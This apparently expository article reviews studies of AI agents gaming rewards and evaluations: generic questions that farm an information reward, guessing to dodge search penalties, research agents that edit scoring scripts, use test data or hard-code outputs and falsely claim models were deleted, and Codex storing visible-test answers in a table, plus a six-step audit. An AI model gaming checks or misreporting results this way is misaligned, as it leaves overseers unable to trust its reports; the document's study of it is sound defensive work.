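If a user asks for a flight and the agent asks for the date, the user's reply makes that date much more likely to appear in the agent's next search. A reply scores ln 5, or about 1.6, if it raises the probability of every token in the agent's next action from 10% to 50%, and zero if it makes no difference to that action.

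Kong and colleagues prove that an agent needs some minimum amount of information to succeed. If the user is equally likely to want any of M things, and the agent must identify the right one with probability at least 1 − δ, then it needs at least

ln M − h(δ) − δ × ln(M − 1)

nats of information, where h(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ). With 1,000 possible requests and a 90% success rate, the minimum is about 5.9 nats. An agent can collect far more than this and still fail. The proof also compares the actual reply with an average over all possible replies, whereas the program uses a fixed placeholder, so the reward used in training only approximates the quantity in the theorem.

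An agent might earn this reward by asking "Could you tell me more?" and getting a long answer. To test for this, Kong and colleagues separated targeted questions, which asked for a specific missing detail such as an order number, from generic open questions. They looked at the tenth of turns with the highest information reward, and compared agents trained with and without a "gate". During training, the model attempts each task five times. The gate reduces the weight of the information reward when some attempts succeed and others fail, because the task results then show which attempts were better.

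| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the highest-paid turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the highest-paid turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average reward for a generic question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, generic questions earned more than targeted ones, and conversations grew longer. Comparing only turns with responses of similar length didn't change which kind of question earned more, with or without the gate.

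Kong and colleagues also trained two models on the information reward alone. One model's average score across the benchmarks rose from 0.27 to 0.31, and the other's fell from 0.33 to 0.32. With the task reward included, they reached 0.46 and 0.48. Information gain was therefore useful as a supplement to the task reward, especially early in training, when all the attempts at a task often failed. On one set of customer-service tasks, over three quarters of the groups of attempts initially had identical outcomes.

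None of this checks whether a reply was true, so a false reply that changes the agent's next action can earn as much as a true one. The users were also simulated, and real customers may lose patience with an agent that keeps asking for details.

### Penalising searches can lead to guessing

An agent can also search too much when it gets no bonus for searching. When Tang and colleagues rewarded an agent only for correct answers, it was searching on almost every question by step 50 of training. Eventually, about half of its searches came after it had enough evidence. Searching sometimes helped and never reduced the reward, so training didn't discourage unnecessary searches.

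They then tried a fixed penalty for each search. The number of searches fell sharply, but so did accuracy, and training collapsed around step 250. The agent had learnt to avoid the penalty by skipping searches it needed.

For example, suppose an agent is right 60% of the time from memory and 75% of the time after a search. If a correct answer earns one point and a search loses 0.2, the agent averages 0.55 points by searching and 0.60 by guessing. Guessing is the right choice if the user would really give up a fifth of the value of a correct answer to avoid a search. But if the developer picked 0.2 only to make the agent search less, the agent may give wrong answers that the user would gladly have accepted more searches to avoid.

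The right amount of searching also changes during training. The share of questions that the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Tang and colleagues therefore keep measuring it, by letting the current agent try each question several times with search and several times without:

- If at least two attempts without search are correct, every search on that question reduces the reward.
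- If no attempt without search is correct but some with search are, the agent loses reward only for searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer.
- In all other cases, searching has no penalty.

The penalty applies only when the agent's answer is fully correct, so the agent gains nothing by skipping a search and guessing wrong. It also starts only after the agent has learnt to use the search tool. Without that delay, a smaller agent's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%.

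With the full method, the smaller agent was more accurate than HiPRAG (45.8% against 43.6%) and made 1.13 searches per question instead of 1.89. The larger agent was slightly less accurate than HiPRAG (48.7% against 49.8%) but made fewer than half as many searches. It still searched on about 46% of the questions it could have answered from memory.

Lucky guesses can count as knowledge in this comparison. If an agent makes four independent guesses at a yes-or-no question, it gets at least two right 69% of the time, and the method would then discourage it from looking up the answer. One lucky attempt with few searches can also set too low a limit for the others. The method also counts a search that confirms a correct answer as waste, although a doctor or lawyer might want that confirmation.

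### Research agents that can reach the scorer

A research agent often writes the code that runs an experiment, and sometimes the code that scores it. In a pilot published in October 2026, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, asked an agent to improve published machine-learning models for scientific problems. They gave it the original papers, code and data for 12 tasks from five benchmarks. They found severe evaluation gaming, meaning that the agent raised its reported score by illegitimate means, in five of the 12. It took four forms:

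- **Selective reporting.** The agent tested its model on a favourable part of the test set and reported that score as the main result.
- **Test-set contamination.** It used information from the test data to choose a model or its settings.
- **Metric manipulation.** It invented a new way of scoring, called the official metric incorrect or edited the scoring script.
- **Direct hard-coding.** It wrote the final outputs into its program or copied predictions from earlier runs. This category also includes false claims that somebody had accidentally deleted the real models.

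Zhong and colleagues point out that this doesn't require malicious intent. Scientific code often lacks a clear metric, a fixed test set or a complete scoring script. An agent that has to fill these gaps has a legitimate reason to write the scoring code and an incentive to make it generous.

They then repaired the code and data, reproduced the published results and divided the work among three agents. The research agent could use only training and validation data. A second agent ran the submitted models on the hidden test, and a third audited the record of the run for cheating. Four research agents worked on 25 tasks from 20 benchmarks, with 12 hours for each run. The auditors flagged none of the runs. Because the tasks changed along with the rules, the comparison with the pilot doesn't show how much of the improvement came from hiding the test.

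On every benchmark, at least one agent beat the published result. Some of the smallest gains, of 1% or 2%, could be luck, because each is the best of four agents' results. But Claude Opus 4.6 improved results by 10.4% on average across all the benchmarks, and that figure doesn't depend on picking the best agent on each benchmark.

Most of these gains came from routine engineering, such as adjusting the learning rate or using a larger model. The agents sometimes described standard techniques as creative ideas. A laboratory that wants a better model would be pleased with the result, but one that wants to understand the science would have learnt little from it.

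*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* distinguishes how often a system proposes novel work from how closely its score matches the work's true quality. The pilot mainly had a scoring problem, which a better evaluator could fix. In the main experiment, the scores were sound but the ideas were ordinary. Instructions to read the literature, try bolder ideas and review progress every hour raised Claude Opus's average gain from 10.4% to 20.1%.

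The best example was a model that predicts how power flows through an electricity grid. With the extra instructions, the agent found that the error metric follows from the laws of physics, so it can be calculated without knowing the right answers. It trained the model mainly on this metric, and the error fell by 91%. A low error meant that the predictions obeyed those laws, which is what an engineer would want, so training directly on the metric was not gaming it.

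### Two coding agents on the same task

An agent can also exploit a scorer that it can't edit. In July 2026, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write a program for an app that checks Quran recitation (*Autoresearch with Coding Agents*). The program had to identify the recited verses from an imperfect speech transcript and split the transcript by verse. Each agent had three runs, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour. A program that did nothing had an error score of 2, and a perfect one would score about zero.

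In the first study, the agents could see all 258 recordings. Claude Code's average error was 0.078 and Codex's was 0.007. But Codex's three programs contained 39, 19 and 41 verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One of Codex's programs recognised a particular garbled transcript and returned the right verse. The scorer printed the correct answers whenever a program made a mistake, and the instructions did not forbid using them.

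Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and refused to write special cases for single recordings. But Askarbekuly and colleagues cite EvilGenie, a benchmark designed to invite cheating, on which both agents did hard-code.

For a second study, the researchers kept 107 recordings hidden, removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the hidden test and isolated each run. Codex stopped hard-coding. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, its general method also had a lower average error than Claude Code's on the hidden recordings, at 0.085 against 0.121 for finding and splitting verses. The visible score in the first study had therefore favoured the agent with the better general method, but it made an advantage of about 30% look like a factor of 11.

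The total score gives the opposite ranking because it also measures whether a program rejects speech that isn't recitation. One Codex program accepted such a recording. The hidden test had only two of them, so this mistake added 0.5 to that run's error and raised Codex's average to 0.251.

Because the researchers made four changes at once, nobody can tell which one stopped the hard-coding. They also tested the agents on only one task, with three runs per agent in each study.

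### Does a longer search make the problem worse?

If agents write brittle programs at first and improve them later, then more time should help. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tested this on 30 programming tasks that ranged from a small file parser to an operating system. The agent could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The measure was

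gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Longer search didn't reliably close this gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and for Codex and Claude Code it grew in the later steps. The 90th-percentile gap, a measure of the worst cases, often grew too. A search strategy that always returned to the best program so far kept the typical gap roughly flat.

The gap between the visible and hidden scores can widen even as the program improves. For example, if the visible score rises from 50% to 90% and the hidden score rises from 45% to 60%, the gap grows from 5 points to 30. But once the visible score is close to 100%, it has almost no room to rise, so any large increase in the gap must come from a fall in the hidden score.

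This clearly happened in one run. An agent had written a real compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, Codex used an existing compiler to work out the expected outputs of the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept it because its visible score was higher.

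Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap between the visible and hidden scores reward hacking. That seems too broad, because the hidden tests are harder and an honest programmer of limited ability would also do worse on them. But the gap measures how much the visible score overstates the program's quality. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size.

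Adding visible tests of combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task. The agent may have needed clearer feedback on the database task, whereas on the compiler task it struggled to satisfy all the tests at once.

### Agents that give up attractive claims too early

All these research and coding tasks had a score to raise, but open-ended research usually doesn't. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments.

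Kirgis and colleagues read the code and logs and found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when their experiments didn't support them. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick results. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent caught all of them before the final draft.

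The reviewers still rejected both papers. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches in 14 hours, gave up on all of them and argued that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

Some collaborators thought that settling on a negative result so early was similar to reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues define reward hacking more narrowly, as deceiving a reviewer into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. The agents did not do that, but the collaborators identified a real problem, because a negative result can also be unsupported.

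Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of working, and a small experiment detects a working idea 30% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. After a negative result, the idea still has a 42% chance of working. If the experiment detected a working idea 90% of the time, a negative result would leave about a 10% chance. Both agents could have run larger experiments, since each spent less than half of its budget for model use.

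The set-up may have encouraged the agents to stop early, because they had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had no answer. When the AI reviews they requested criticised a draft's basic design, they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. These are only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, but the result shows that preventing cheating isn't enough to produce knowledge.

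### Differences between models

Models with similar visible scores can differ greatly in the quality of their work. When Zhao and colleagues compared several models on their programming tasks, all of them passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker models passed far fewer of the hidden ones. Even the strongest models did worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. A laboratory that switches to a cheaper model may therefore see no change in the visible score even though the work gets worse.

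| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even a low rate of cheating matters when a laboratory runs an agent many times and keeps the best result. If 0.6% of runs involve cheating, 100 independent runs have a 45% chance of including at least one that does. At a rate of 13.9%, ten runs have a 78% chance. If cheating produces the highest scores, the laboratory will probably pick a run that cheated, just as the search in SpecBench picked the table of stored answers.

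### An audit in six steps

The order of these steps matters because the later ones rely on records and hidden data that somebody has to set up before the agent starts.

1. **Fix the question and the metric.** Write down what the agent should find out, how to calculate the score, which data count and how large an effect would matter. If the score has several parts, report each one, since a single recording decided the total in the Quran study. This step catches favourable subsets and metrics that the agent changed after seeing the results. It misses a metric that was wrong from the start, and it doesn't guarantee a good experiment. In the rerun by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses in advance and still ran experiments that were too small.

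2. **Keep the scorer out of reach.** Store the test data and the scoring code where the agent can't open them. Failure reports can show the agent's own outputs but should never show the correct answers. Start each run from a clean copy, without files or notes from earlier runs. In the Quran study, one Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared project history, and Claude Code twice saved notes for future runs. When there is no numerical test, hide the marking criteria instead, as Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, did.

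This step prevents edited scoring scripts and most hard-coding. It misses answers that the model remembers from its original training, and programs that fit the visible data too closely. Someone should also read the record of the run, because the final program may not show how the agent produced it. AI auditors can help with this. Zhong and colleagues' auditors caught every known case of cheating from their pilot, but these auditors may miss other kinds. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark with 54 kinds of reward hack, on which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the hacks.

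3. **Count every run.** Keep an automatic log that the agent can't edit, and include failed runs, abandoned ideas and work by subordinate agents. If an agent makes 40 independent comparisons and none of the effects is real, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one that is significant at the 5% level. The log reveals selective reporting and allows a correction for luck. It doesn't show whether any particular run was honest, or how many options the agent considered and rejected without testing them.

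4. **Rerun the work independently.** First run the agent's code on a clean machine with new random numbers. This catches invented results, lucky runs and programs that depend on leftover files. Then ask another person or agent to rebuild the experiment from the written description, which can expose important choices that the report left out. Falck and colleagues turned 100 papers into tasks of this kind by removing results figures and asking agents to reproduce them. Their AI judge can rerun the agent's code, but it has only ten minutes, so it can't repeat a long experiment.

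If an agent answered questions by searching, you can rerun it with search switched off. If its answers are just as accurate, the searches added little except perhaps confirmation. A rerun won't reveal a mistake that both runs share. For example, if test answers leaked into the training data, a rerun with the same data will produce the same excellent score.

5. **Test on new data.** Collect the data after the agent has finished, preferably from a different source, and include cases that combine skills the visible tests checked separately. This catches stored answers, leaks and methods that only work on the original data. A small test can easily miss rare problems. A program that wrongly accepts 78% of recordings without any recitation would still pass a test with two of them about 5% of the time. A good result also doesn't explain why the method works.

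6. **Ask which decision the finding changes.** The decision might be to adopt a new model, pay for a larger trial or drop an idea. This catches findings that are true but too small to matter, and negative results that are too weak to justify giving up. It doesn't test whether a finding is true, because a false one can change a decision just as easily, so it can't replace the earlier steps. It can also undervalue discoveries whose uses nobody has thought of yet. The laboratory can keep a record of those without rewarding the agent for producing more of them.
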